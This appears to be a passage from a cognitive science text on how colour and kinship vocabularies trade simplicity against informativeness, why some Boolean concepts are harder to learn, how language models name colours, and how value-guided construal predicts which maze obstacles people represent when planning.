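Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, measure how well a vocabulary compresses colours into words. They use the information bottleneck, a method closely related to rate-distortion theory. A speaker sees a colour and wants to tell a listener about it. Because vision is imprecise, the speaker's mental state is a distribution m(u), spread over the colours u that look similar. The speaker chooses a word w with probability q(w|m). The listener knows how the speaker uses words, and interprets w as an average of the states that could have prompted it:

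m̂_w(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

The vocabulary's complexity is I(M;W), the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's mental state. Its accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits it gives the listener about the colour. The best vocabulary minimises

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β is the value of a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity. The best vocabularies for different values of β form a curve, and no vocabulary can be more accurate than the one on the curve with the same complexity.

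Suppose people mention four shades equally often, two reds and two blues. Someone who sees one of them is 75 per cent sure which it is and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it is the other shade of the same colour.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| A word for the reds and a word for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 |
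| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 |

The two vocabularies with two words are equally complex, but the one that groups similar shades is much more accurate. Going from two words to four doubles the complexity and adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because the speaker often can't tell the similar shades apart. The red and blue words are best when β is between 1 and 4. Above 4, separate words for the shades start to be worthwhile, but the best speaker uses them inconsistently at first. This follows from the general solution,

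q(w|m) ∝ q(w) exp(−β D[m‖m̂_w])

where D measures how far the listener's interpretation is from the speaker's mental state. It has the same form as the earlier solution for choosing actions, with misunderstanding as the penalty.

### How close languages come to the curve

Zaslavsky and her colleagues placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard model of colour vision in which the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look. They used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, and tested the theory on languages left out of that estimate. These languages fell short of the best trade-off by an average of only 0.18 bits.

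Almost any sensible vocabulary might come this close, so the researchers compared each language with 39 artificial variants, made by shifting its colour words sideways across the chart of chips. This moved every boundary to a different hue but kept the number of words the same. In 93 per cent of languages, the real vocabulary had a better trade-off than all 39 variants, and the other 7 per cent beat most of theirs. The real boundaries therefore suit the assumed colour space and needs better than shifted ones do, although estimating needs from real vocabularies may have given those vocabularies an advantage.

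As β rises, the best vocabulary gains new categories at particular values, roughly in Berlin and Kay's order. The theory predicts inconsistent naming near these values, and real languages show it too. Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, each have six major colour categories, but Dyimini speakers agree much more on what to call blue. The theory places both languages at similar values of β, just above the one where a blue category appears. It fits the simplest vocabularies badly, because it predicts an early word for yellow, but the languages with the fewest categories mainly have words for black, white and red.

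### Perception, need and cost

These results depend on assumptions about how often people mention each colour. If the model assumes that people mention every colour equally often, the average shortfall rises only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, so languages still look efficient. But the mismatch between real and predicted colour categories rises from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many different vocabularies can be nearly optimal, so predicting which one a language has requires knowing how often its speakers mention each colour. Inferring those frequencies from colour names invites the same objection as inferring utilities from choices. Testing on languages left out of the fitting guards against overfitting, but it doesn't measure the frequencies independently. When Zaslavsky and colleagues tried an estimate based on photographs, it fitted the naming data less well.

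The photographic data came from Edward Gibson and colleagues, who in 2017 measured how often colours appear in objects rather than backgrounds, since people probably talk more about objects. According to the review *Do we feel colours?*, all known languages have more basic categories for warm colours than for cool ones. The review attributes this to a greater need to talk about warm colours, but notes that perception may also contribute, since people can see smaller physical differences between warm colours.

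Gibson and colleagues also studied the Tsimane', a non-industrial people in Bolivia. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* cites their finding that the Tsimane' use colour words only to tell familiar artificial objects apart, whereas English speakers use them for objects of all kinds. People surrounded by manufactured goods may have more reason to distinguish shades. *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals* notes that the Tsimane' also tend to use one word for green and blue.

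This makes it hard to interpret β as a measure of a cognitive limit. A low β could mean that people find extra complexity difficult or that they have little need for accuracy about colour. Nothing here suggests that the Tsimane' have worse memories than English speakers, and how they use colour words is a more natural explanation for their coarser naming.

The value of β also depends on how precise colour vision is assumed to be. In the main analysis the average was 1.03, so the researchers concluded that accuracy carries only slightly more weight than simplicity in languages. When they assumed much less precise vision, as earlier studies had, the average rose to 1.77. The languages' average shortfall rose less, to 0.26 bits, so the finding that they are near-optimal is more secure than the conclusion about how they weight accuracy and simplicity.

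Perception may also differ between populations. Some researchers think that strong sunlight browns people's eye lenses, which leads their languages to use one word for green and blue. Critics object that the visual system compensates for such changes, and prefer an explanation based on communicative needs, as Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Reply to: Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*.

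A larger vocabulary gives a whole community more to learn, since a new colour word is useless until other people know it. But I(M;W) measures the information in each use of a word, not the number of words people have to remember. A word that people use for 1 per cent of colours adds at most about 0.08 bits to I(M;W), yet every speaker has to learn it. An earlier theory by Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay counted major colour words instead, which is closer to a limit on memory. In an updated version of that theory, languages fell 0.70 bits short of the best trade-off.

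This seems to favour a penalty per bit over a penalty per word. However, the two theories predicted the most common word for each chip about equally well. The bottleneck did better mainly at predicting how much people's answers vary, and the data pool answers from all speakers of a language. If half the speakers always call a turquoise chip "green" and the other half always call it "blue", the pooled data look the same as if every speaker switched between the words.

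Speakers of the same language often disagree about colour words. *The color communication game* suggests that colour vocabularies vary considerably within a language, which would seem to make communication harder. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found little agreement about the names of most colours among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. But when the researchers compared how individuals used their words, they found rudimentary forms of the categories common in other languages. Some of the soft boundaries that the theory treats as efficient may therefore be disagreements between people.

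### Words for relatives

Kinship is a different kind of test from colour because speakers rarely confuse one relative with another. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, Kemp and Regier (2012) argue that kinship vocabularies also balance simplicity against informativeness. They measured complexity as the smallest number of logical rules needed to define all the words in a system. "Mother", for example, might combine "parent" and "female".

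Communicative cost is how uncertain the listener remains about which relative the speaker means. If the listener gives the intended relative u a probability of q(u|w) after hearing the word w, the average cost is

Σ p(u) log₂ [1/q(u|w)]

where p(u) is how often people mention that relative, which Kemp and Regier estimated from collections of text. The English word "grandmother" covers two relatives. If people mention both equally often, the word leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If they mention the mother's mother three times as often as the father's mother, the average falls to 0.81 bits. Vietnamese has separate words for maternal and paternal grandparents, which removes this cost but requires extra rules.

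Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, reports that the study covered 487 systems and 56 relatives, which people could group in about 10⁵⁵ ways. The real systems cluster in the small region where systems are simple and lose little information in communication. Nearly all the possible systems are arbitrary groupings, so a real system can easily do better than a typical one. The real systems also come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and information loss, which is stronger evidence that this trade-off shapes them.

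Stephen Levinson has three objections. First, many of the kinship systems may descend from common ancestors, so the 487 languages may provide far fewer independent cases. Second, social organisation also matters. Crow systems tend to occur in societies with clans traced through mothers, and their mirror image, Omaha systems, in societies with clans traced through fathers. Third, showing that a system is efficient does not explain where its categories came from.

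The choice of complexity measure matters even more for kinship than for colour. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, replace logical rules with mutual information and assume that speakers never confuse relatives. They show that the listener's average uncertainty, L, is then

L = H(U) − C + (the cost of the listener misjudging how the speaker uses words)

where C is the complexity, I(U;W). If the listener knows exactly how the speaker uses words, the last term is zero and every possible system lies on the curve of best trade-offs. Take eight relatives whom people mention equally often, and give them four words that each cover two relatives. Complexity is 2 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, whether one word covers both grandmothers or a mother and a nephew. Information alone therefore can't explain why languages prefer the natural grouping. Kemp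 and Regier's rules can, because "grandmother" has a short definition and "mother or nephew" does not. With colours, blurred perception does the same work by making it costly to group colours that look different.

In *Simple kinship systems are more learnable*, Smith, Frank and colleagues found that people learned simpler artificial kinship systems more easily.

### Passing a vocabulary on

Learning could also explain how a vocabulary becomes efficient without anyone designing it. In an iterated-learning experiment, one person learns part of an artificial language and uses it, and the next person learns from a sample of what the first produced. Jing Xu and colleagues published such an experiment in 2013, with 20 chains of 13 generations. Each chain began with a random division of the 330 chips among two to six invented words. Participants saw some of the chips with their words and then named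 all 330. Over the generations, the categories became more regular and more like those in the World Color Survey. In 2025, Nathaniel Imel and colleagues found that the chains also moved close to the bottleneck curve.

In theory, if the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same expectations, a long enough chain of them will produce vocabularies that reflect those expectations, whatever vocabulary the chain started with. The experiment therefore suggests that individual learners favour efficient vocabularies. But the participants already knew the colour words of their own language, which may have shaped their expectations.

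Some researchers argue that learning favours only simplicity, and that people keep a vocabulary informative because they need to understand one another. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated learning and communication with neural networks. The two processes together produced efficient vocabularies that resembled human ones, and neither did so as clearly alone.

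### Colour naming by language models

Large language models learn from human text and are not trained to minimise the bottleneck objective. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 of them to name the 330 chips in English. Many did poorly, often using less complex colour vocabularies than English speakers do. Larger models did better, especially those trained to follow instructions. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers. Showing the larger models a picture of the colour instead of its red, green and blue values did not improve their naming and sometimes made it worse.

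*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that naming depends on more than visual input. In one family of models that share a visual component, common colour words made up 73 per cent of answers with the smallest language model, 60 per cent with a larger one and 79 per cent with the largest.

Models that name colours in English might be copying their training data. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore repeated the iterated-learning experiment with four models, using invented words and describing the colours only as numerical "features". All four turned random vocabularies into efficient ones, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's vocabularies covered the same range of complexity as human languages and were more efficient than those in the human chains. Shifting its categories to other hues made them significantly less efficient. The results for the other models were less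 conclusive.

This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating English colour words. They may still have used what they had learned about colour, since red, green and blue values are common online and a model might recognise them. All the models struggled with the English task when the researchers gave them CIELAB coordinates. Gemini also struggled to categorise circles described by pairs of numbers, but formed compact categories when it saw pictures of them. It seems to need a format in which it can already tell which things are similar.

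The other three models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, ended up with simpler vocabularies than many human languages. The condition with 14 words required them to use 84 examples, and Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that these models are worse at learning from many examples in a prompt. If so, this limit on learning made their categories coarser. But the four models, all from early 2025 or before, also differ in size and training, so a clearer test would vary how many examples a single model can use.

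## Why some concepts are harder to learn than others

Everyday categories follow features that occur together, such as beaks and wings. Experimenters can remove these correlations by using objects in which every combination of features is equally common. People still find some ways of grouping such objects much harder to learn than others, so the difference must come from the logical structure of the concepts or from the learner.

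### Six ways to divide eight objects

Eight shapes can cover every combination of black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of them as the members of a concept, but many of these have the same structure. "The black shapes" and "the large shapes", for example, both depend on a single feature. Grouping the concepts by structure leaves six types, which Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared in 1961.

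| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| I | The black shapes |
| II | The black squares and the white triangles |
| III | The large black shapes and the small squares |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of the features black, square and large |
| V | The black shapes, but with the small white triangle in place of the small black one |
| VI | The large black square and the three shapes that differ from it in exactly two features |

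Shepard and his colleagues counted the errors people made before they could classify the shapes reliably. People made the fewest errors on Type I, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. In Type VI, changing any one feature of a shape moves it into or out of the concept, so someone who knows only two of its features can only guess.

### Boolean complexity

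Jacob Feldman, who later helped to develop the compression account of chunks, proposed an explanation in 2000. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula that defines it. Let a stand for white, b for triangular and c for small, and let a′ mean "not a", so that a′ is black. Write ab for "a and b", and a + b for "a or b". A full list of the members of Type II is

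a′b′c′ + a′b′c + abc′ + abc

Listing the members of a concept can take a long formula. For example, a′b′c′ + a′b′c + abc′ + abc, where a′ means "not a", mentions features 12 times. The formula a′b′ + ab defines the same concept with four mentions. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* measures a concept's complexity by the number of mentions in its shortest formula. The six types of concept with three binary features and four members have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match their order of difficulty exactly. On Feldman's account, a concept is easy to learn if a short description can replace the list of its members.

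Feldman tested this on 41 types of concept in six families, covering every type with three or four features and two to four members. Each of the 215 participants worked on one family. They learned to recognise species of "amoebas" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all the members in the upper half of a screen and all the other amoebas in the lower half. The display lasted 5 seconds per member, or 10 to 20 seconds in total. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and judged whether each belonged to the species.

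Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. When a concept had unequal numbers of members and non-members, Feldman also tested a version with the two sets swapped, and people were more accurate when the members were the smaller set. Complexity and this advantage for smaller sets together explained half the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Within single families of concepts, complexity explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variation, but two of the families had only three types, too few for a demanding test.

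The preference for small sets helps explain why earlier experiments found "and" rules easier than "or" rules, even though both can mention the same number of features. "Black and square" includes one of the four combinations of colour and shape, while "black or square" includes three and leaves out only the white triangles. Both rules separate one combination from the other three, so Feldman attributes the advantage of "and" to its smaller set of members. Boolean complexity doesn't explain the preference for small sets, however, because a concept and its opposite always have equally short formulas.

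### Shorter formulas than Feldman's

Finding the shortest formula takes a great deal of computation, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas. His formula for Type III is a′(bc)′ + ab′c, meaning "black but not a small triangle, or a small white square". It has six mentions. But the example in the table suggests a shorter one:

a′c′ + b′c

The first part picks out the two large black shapes and the second picks out the two small squares, so four mentions are enough. Type IV also has a shorter formula, a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′, with five mentions.

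The shorter formulas give corrected complexities of 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Vigo (2006) pointed out that these fail to predict the human order. They wrongly predict that Type III is as easy as Type II and that Types III, IV and V differ from one another. The following year, Lafond and colleagues revised the complexity of 148 of the 253 concepts in Feldman's larger catalogue. They also found that people used longer rules than necessary, in a way that fits a model where learners try a simple rule and then add exceptions. Feldman's formulas for Types III, IV and V have roughly this form, since each starts with "black" and then corrects it. This may be why his longer formulas predict difficulty better than the shortest ones.

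### Counting what stays the same

Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, proposes a measure that doesn't require a search for the shortest formula. Imagine changing one feature of every member, for example by turning black shapes white and white shapes black. Some of the resulting shapes may still belong to the concept. Let sᵢ be the share that do when feature i changes, and combine the shares for all the features into

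Φ = √(Σ sᵢ²)

The predicted difficulty of a concept with n members is n/(Φ + 1). In Type I, changing the colour removes every black shape from the concept, but changing the shape or size removes none, so the shares of members that stay in the concept are 0, 1 and 1. This gives Φ = 1.41 and a difficulty of 1.66. In Type III, each share is one half, which gives a difficulty of 2.14. In Type VI, every change removes all the members, so Φ is zero and the difficulty is 4. The predictions for Types I to VI are 1.66, 2, 2.14, 2.14, 2.34 and 4, close to the human order.

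The measure also makes "black and square" easier than "black or square" (1 versus 1.54), without a separate term for small sets. It explained 64 per cent of the variation in Feldman's data for the 41 types, compared with 45 per cent for Feldman's original complexities and 42 per cent for the corrected ones. Vigo suggests that people look for what stays the same and find a concept hard when this search demands too much of working memory, but he did not measure or vary those demands.

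### Inferring a rule from examples

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, treat learning as an inference about which rule is correct. Their model, Rational Rules, builds each possible rule through a series of random choices, such as which feature to mention and whether to add another condition. A longer rule takes more choices, so it starts with a lower probability. The model then reduces the probability of a rule for each example that the rule gets wrong:

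P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) e^(−bQ)

Here Q is the number of examples the rule gets wrong, and b sets how reluctant the learner is to dismiss an example as a fluke. Suppose a learner has seen nine examples, and a rule with one feature mention gets two of them wrong while a rule with four feature mentions gets them all right. The shorter rule starts out tens of thousands of times more probable. If b is 1, its two errors reduce this advantage by a factor of only about 7, so it remains more probable. If b is 6, they reduce it by a factor of more than 160,000, and the longer rule becomes more probable.

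Repeating the same examples has the same effect in the model as raising b, so the model starts with simple, rough rules and moves towards longer, accurate ones. Similarly, in an experiment that Goodman and colleagues reanalysed, people first relied on single features that usually gave the right answer, and later on a combination of two features that always did.

When b is 3, the model predicts error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent for the six types, which matches their order of difficulty for people. The model does worse on Type III than on Type II, even though their perfect rules are equally short, because a rule as simple as "black" classifies six of the eight shapes correctly in Type III, as it does in Types IV and V. A learner who settles for that rule gets 25 per cent of the shapes wrong, about what the model predicts. In Type II no single feature is better than guessing,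 so a learner has less reason to choose a simple rule over the perfect one.

The Rational Rules model gives short rules higher prior probability because of how it generates rules, without any penalty for using memory. But when Goodman and colleagues apply the model to individuals, they suggest that each person ends up with one rule or a few, chosen roughly in proportion to the rules' probabilities, because keeping track of every possible rule would take too much memory.

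### The choice of logical operations

Boolean complexity depends on which operations a formula may use. A formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" needs four feature mentions to say that a shape is either black or square but not both. If exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both", is also a basic operation, or primitive, two mentions are enough. The next table shows how adding exclusive-or changes the shortest formulas for the six types.

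| Type | Feldman's complexity | Shortest with "and", "or" and "not" | Shortest with exclusive-or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

If formulas can use exclusive-or, Type VI has a shorter formula than Types III and IV, although people find it much harder to learn. The description-length account can therefore explain the order in which people find the types difficult only if people lack exclusive-or as a primitive, or rarely use it. Translating descriptions from one language into another adds at most a fixed amount to their length. That amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily reverse the order of concepts whose formulas mention features only one to ten times.

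*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) infers which primitives people have from how they learn concepts. Participants learned more than 100 concepts, including some that depend on relations, such as "there is another object of the same shape". Different sets of primitives make different concepts short to express, so each set predicts different learning curves. A rich set of Boolean operations matched people's answers best, even though "not both" alone is enough to build all the others. The best-matching set also included "some" and "all" applied to objects, but not to sets or properties of objects.

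The method assumes that people prefer rules that are short in their own mental language. If researchers could choose a new set of primitives for each concept, they could make any result fit. Using one set for more than 100 concepts makes this much harder. Piantadosi and colleagues also note that the primitives adults use need not be innate, since people may have built some of them from simpler ones earlier in life. So a concept that is hard for one person could be easy for someone with different experience.

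### Learners who find Type II harder

According to *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014), the usual order of difficulty applies only to adults who classify objects with features that are easy to tell apart, such as size and shape. In other cases, Type II tends to be harder than Types III, IV and V. The full order is then I, IV, III, V, II, VI, from easiest to hardest.

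Adults showed this order in a 1996 experiment by Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri, who used colours that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. People find it difficult to judge one of these dimensions while ignoring the others. Four rhesus monkeys also found Type II harder than Types III to V in a 2004 study. Children aged three, five and eight found Type II the hardest of the first four types in a 2008 study by John Paul Minda and colleagues. The monkey and child studies are weaker evidence than the colour experiment because they don't clearly establish the order of Types III, IV and V.

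We would expect the alternative order from learners who rely on single features. In Type IV, each of the three features alone classifies six of the eight shapes correctly. Two features do so in Type III, one in Type V and none in Type II. Rational Rules also predicts that Type II is harder than Types III to V when b is 1 and the model relies mostly on one-feature rules, though Goodman and colleagues say this match may be accidental.

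Adults don't always find Type II easier, even when the features are easy to separate. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that Type II had its usual advantage only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Some people learned it very quickly and others slowly, so its average difficulty depends on the mix of people in a study.

Pape and colleagues account for both orders with a measure based on entropy. For every possible choice of zero, one, two or three features, they calculate how many bits of uncertainty about a shape's category remain, on average, once a learner knows those features. They then take either the minimum or the mean for each number of features and add up the four results.

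In Type II, a learner who knows no features has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing any single feature doesn't reduce it. Colour and shape together remove all of it, but the other two pairs of features leave the full bit. If the learner can choose the best pair, the uncertainty with zero, one, two and three features known adds up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 bits. If every pair counts equally, the average for two features is 0.67 bits and the total is 2.67. In Type IV, every feature is equally useful. One feature leaves 0.81 bits and two leave 0.5, so the total is 2.31 bits whether or not the learner can choose.

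| Type | Total with the minimum | Total with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 |
| II | 2 | 2.67 |
| III | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 3 | 3 |

The minimum gives the usual order and the mean gives the alternative order. This makes psychological sense, because only a learner who can attend to colour and shape separately from size can benefit from choosing those two features. The totals explained 83 per cent of the variation in errors across the six types in the usual setting and 97 per cent in the experiment with colours. But there are only six types, and Pape and colleagues already knew both orders when they proposed the measure. Across six families of concepts with easily separated features, the minimum predicted error rates about as well as Boolean complexity in two families, less well in three and much better in one. Nobody had yet tested children,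 monkeys or adults shown hard-to-separate features on concepts beyond the original six types.

### Similarity to remembered examples

Another family of models explains difficulty without rules. In the Generalized Context Model, which Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, people remember individual examples and put a new object in the category whose examples it resembles most. Similarity falls exponentially as the differences between objects grow, as in Shepard's law of generalisation. People can also attend to some features more than others in this model.

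Suppose that each difference in colour, shape or size cuts the similarity between two items to a fifth, and that people choose a category in proportion to the total similarity of its examples. With equal attention to all three features, they classify 72 per cent of items correctly in Type II and 79 per cent in Type IV. If they shift their attention from size to colour and shape, accuracy on Type II rises to 85 per cent. This shift doesn't help in Type IV, because all three features matter equally. Selective attention can therefore make Type II easier than Type IV even if people don't use a logical formula. ALCOVE, a neural network model based on similar ideas, produces the usual order of difficulty when it can learn how much attention to give each feature, but makes Type II harder than Types III to V when it can't.

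A learner who is unsure which rule is right can find some members of a category more typical than others. Similarity also seems to explain this effect, which strict rules appear to rule out. Goodman and colleagues fitted the Rational Rules model to an experiment in which people learned two categories from nine examples. One new object resembled most of the examples in the first category, and people put it there 82 per cent of the time, more often than most of the examples they had studied. Rational Rules predicted this because its most probable rules all put the object in that category. The model explained 98 per cent of the variation with one adjustable parameter, while an earlier similarity model explained 96 per cent with at least four.

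Rule models do better on some wider tests. Vigo cites a result of Feldman's in which ALCOVE explained 21 per cent of the variation across all 76 versions of the amoeba concepts and his own measure explained 42 per cent. Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs, in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, also found that a model with a language of rules predicted people's generalisations better than two versions of the Generalized Context Model. Similarity models also do not easily explain how people combine simple concepts into complex ones. But Piantadosi and colleagues accept that many everyday concepts may not be rules, especially basic-level categories of natural things.

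### How much of the difficulty is mathematical?

Logical structure does not fully determine how hard a concept is to learn, so Feldman's conclusion that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a peculiarly human bias is too strong. Type II has the same logical structure whether the objects are shapes or patches of colour, yet its place in the order of difficulty changes. Labels can matter too. Pertsova (2012), in *Linguistic categorization and complexity*, models how the same division of objects into two groups can differ in difficulty depending on whether the second group has its own label or is simply treated as non-members of the first.

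Part of the difficulty comes from the mathematical structure of the concepts. Perfect classification requires one feature in Type I, two in Type II and all three in the other types, whichever logical operations the learner uses. Type VI is also the only type in which no pair of features reduces uncertainty about the category. These differences fit with Type I being the easiest and Type VI the hardest in both orders.

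But these facts make learning difficult only for someone with limited memory or attention. Feldman's participants saw every amoeba with its label and were then tested on the same amoebas, so someone who could remember the whole screen would have found every type equally easy. A short rule helps because it leaves less to remember, although people may also look for simple rules out of habit. Feldman used the same study time for every type in a family, so his experiment can't separate these explanations. Giving some people more time on the same concept would help show how much of its difficulty depends on limits in memory and attention.

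The experiment with colours comes closer to such a test because it made selective attention harder without changing the concepts' logical structure. It also changed how similar the objects looked, so the learner's capacity wasn't the only thing that changed. But Type II became harder than Types III, IV and V, as we would expect if its usual advantage depends on being able to ignore the irrelevant feature.

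## How people choose which parts of a task to represent

Ignoring an irrelevant feature makes a concept easier to learn, and ignoring irrelevant objects can make a plan easier to compute. In *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho points to eye-movement recordings from the 1960s, in which expert chess players focused on how a few of the pieces interact. Value-guided construal is a theory of how people select which parts of a task to represent when they plan.

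### Planning in a simpler task

Ho and colleagues treat a task as a collection of cause-effect relations. For example, in a living room, walking into the couch makes you stop, and pulling the coffee table moves it. A construal is a subset of these relations. Someone whose construal includes the table but not the couch may plan to drag the table backwards and end up bumping into the couch.

Each relation φᵢ assigns a probability to every possible result of an action. The simplified task multiplies the probabilities from the relations in the construal c and rescales them so that they add up to one:

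P_c(s′|s,a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′|s,a), over the relations in c

For example, a maze might have a movement relation under which pressing "right" moves a player one square with probability 0.99999 and leaves them in place with probability 0.00001. An obstacle's relation gives zero probability to entering its squares. If an obstacle is directly to the player's right, multiplying the two relations leaves staying in place as the only possible result, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. A player who leaves the obstacle out of the construal expects to walk through it.

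The best plan in the simplified task is π_c. Its score, U(π_c), is the total reward it would earn in the real task, where the couch and the obstacles are still there. The value of representation is this score minus the number of relations in the construal:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Finding the best construal involves two nested searches. The inner search computes the best plan for one construal. The outer search tries each construal in turn, scores the resulting plan in the real task and keeps the construal with the highest value. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 construals to try. One of them contains all seven obstacles, so anyone who followed this procedure would solve the full task along the way and save no effort.

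Ho and colleagues use the procedure to calculate what an ideal planner would represent, but leave open how people find good construals. TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?* raises the possibility that people start with a very simple construal and add details as needed. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) tests a model of this kind.

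### A maze with three obstacles

Suppose fixed walls leave three corridors between the start and the goal. The straight corridor takes 6 steps, the upper one 10 and the lower one 12. Obstacle A blocks the straight corridor and obstacle B blocks the upper one. Obstacle C stands at the end of a long dead end that leads away from the goal. Because the corridors differ in length, there is always exactly one shortest route.

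As in Ho and colleagues' model, the player loses 1 point for the first step and 1 per cent less for each step after that, until reaching the goal. Twelve steps therefore score −(1 − 0.99¹²)/0.01, or about −11.4. The plan sets a fixed direction for each square, so a player who runs into an ignored obstacle keeps pushing against it for ever, which scores −1/0.01 = −100.

| Obstacles represented | Planned route | Score in the real maze | Value after subtracting the number of obstacles |
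|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight | −100 (stuck at A) | −100 |
| A | Upper | −100 (stuck at B) | −101 |
| B | Straight | −100 (stuck at A) | −101 |
| A and B | Lower | −11.4 | −13.4 |
| A, B and C | Lower | −11.4 | −14.4 |

The best construal contains A and B. The player needs to represent B even though the final path stays away from it, because otherwise the upper corridor would look better. Adding C loses a point without changing the path.

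Ho and colleagues also describe a quick test, in which an obstacle matters if removing it would change the best route. Removing A opens the 6-step route and removing B opens the 10-step one, while removing C has no effect. But the test can fail when obstacles duplicate each other. If two obstacles blocked the upper corridor, removing either one alone would change nothing, yet the player would still have to represent one of them.

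The exact penalty for representing an obstacle hardly matters in this maze. Representing A and B but not C is best for any penalty above zero and up to about 44 points per obstacle. This is because ignoring obstacles can only add routes. The shortest route in the simplified maze is either also the shortest route in the real maze, in which case ignoring obstacles does no harm, or it runs into an ignored obstacle, which does serious harm.

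Ties between routes allow some intermediate cases. If the player chose at random among equally short routes, and only one in a hundred ran into a particular obstacle, representing that obstacle would save about 0.9 points on average, less than the 1-point penalty for representing it. Without ties, the layout of the maze and the position of the goal determine which obstacles are left out, given any penalty for representing them, however small. This is close to the world explanation. It differs from the earlier example with four kinds of street, where a higher penalty made it worth dropping useful distinctions.

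### What people noticed

To turn these values into predictions, Ho and colleagues assumed that people choose a construal with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c)/α)

When α is 0.1, a construal with a one-point advantage over another is about 22,000 times as likely. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of all the construals that include it. In the three-obstacle maze, predicted awareness is nearly 1 for A and B and nearly 0 for C.

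In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a circle through twelve mazes, each on an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles and a cross of walls in the middle. After each maze, they rated their awareness of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1. Rated awareness rose by 0.13 for every standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

Another experiment, with 162 people, tested whether people simply noticed the obstacles they passed. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, the researchers also stopped them after two steps and asked for the ratings straight away. The model still predicted awareness on these shortened trials, with an effect of 0.11, so walking along the route can't explain the whole result.

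Ratings of awareness are an indirect measure of what a person used in planning. A reviewer raised this about *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, a later study of the same task by Castanheira and colleagues. The researchers replied that they chose awareness reports to allow comparison with the earlier work and with research on consciousness, and that other measures were possible. They also found that attention spills over to nearby obstacles, so a high rating does not always mean that an obstacle mattered to the plan.

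Ho and colleagues used a stricter memory test with four "critical" mazes. Each contained obstacles like B, which affect the best plan but are far from the path it takes. After finishing a maze, 78 people chose which of two locations an obstacle had been in and then rated their confidence. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles to which the model gave a higher probability. This result doesn't depend on people's ability to report their own past awareness, and it is hard to explain by attention to the path alone.

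### Looking, walking and planning

Some obstacles may also be easier to remember because of their shape or position, regardless of the task. The researchers therefore showed the critical mazes to 88 new people only as patterns and told them to press a key if a red dot appeared. Each person saw a pattern for as long as someone in the original experiment had spent planning. Another 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Both groups then answered the same memory questions.

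Value-guided construal still predicted the planners' memory after the researchers controlled for how well these two groups remembered each obstacle. Its estimated effect on accuracy fell by only about a tenth. Its estimated effect on confidence fell by more than half, so much of the confidence effect could come from seeing the maze or moving through it. The accuracy result is therefore better evidence that planning itself changed what people remembered.

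Two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, recorded attention during planning instead of testing memory afterwards. The obstacles were hidden, and people could uncover one at a time by moving the mouse over it. The model predicted both which obstacles they uncovered and how long they looked at them, so the earlier results are unlikely to have come only from the way memories fade or from guesses at the end of a trial. However, hiding the obstacles changed the task somewhat, because people had to uncover an obstacle before they could tell whether it was irrelevant. How long they looked may therefore be more informative than whether they looked.

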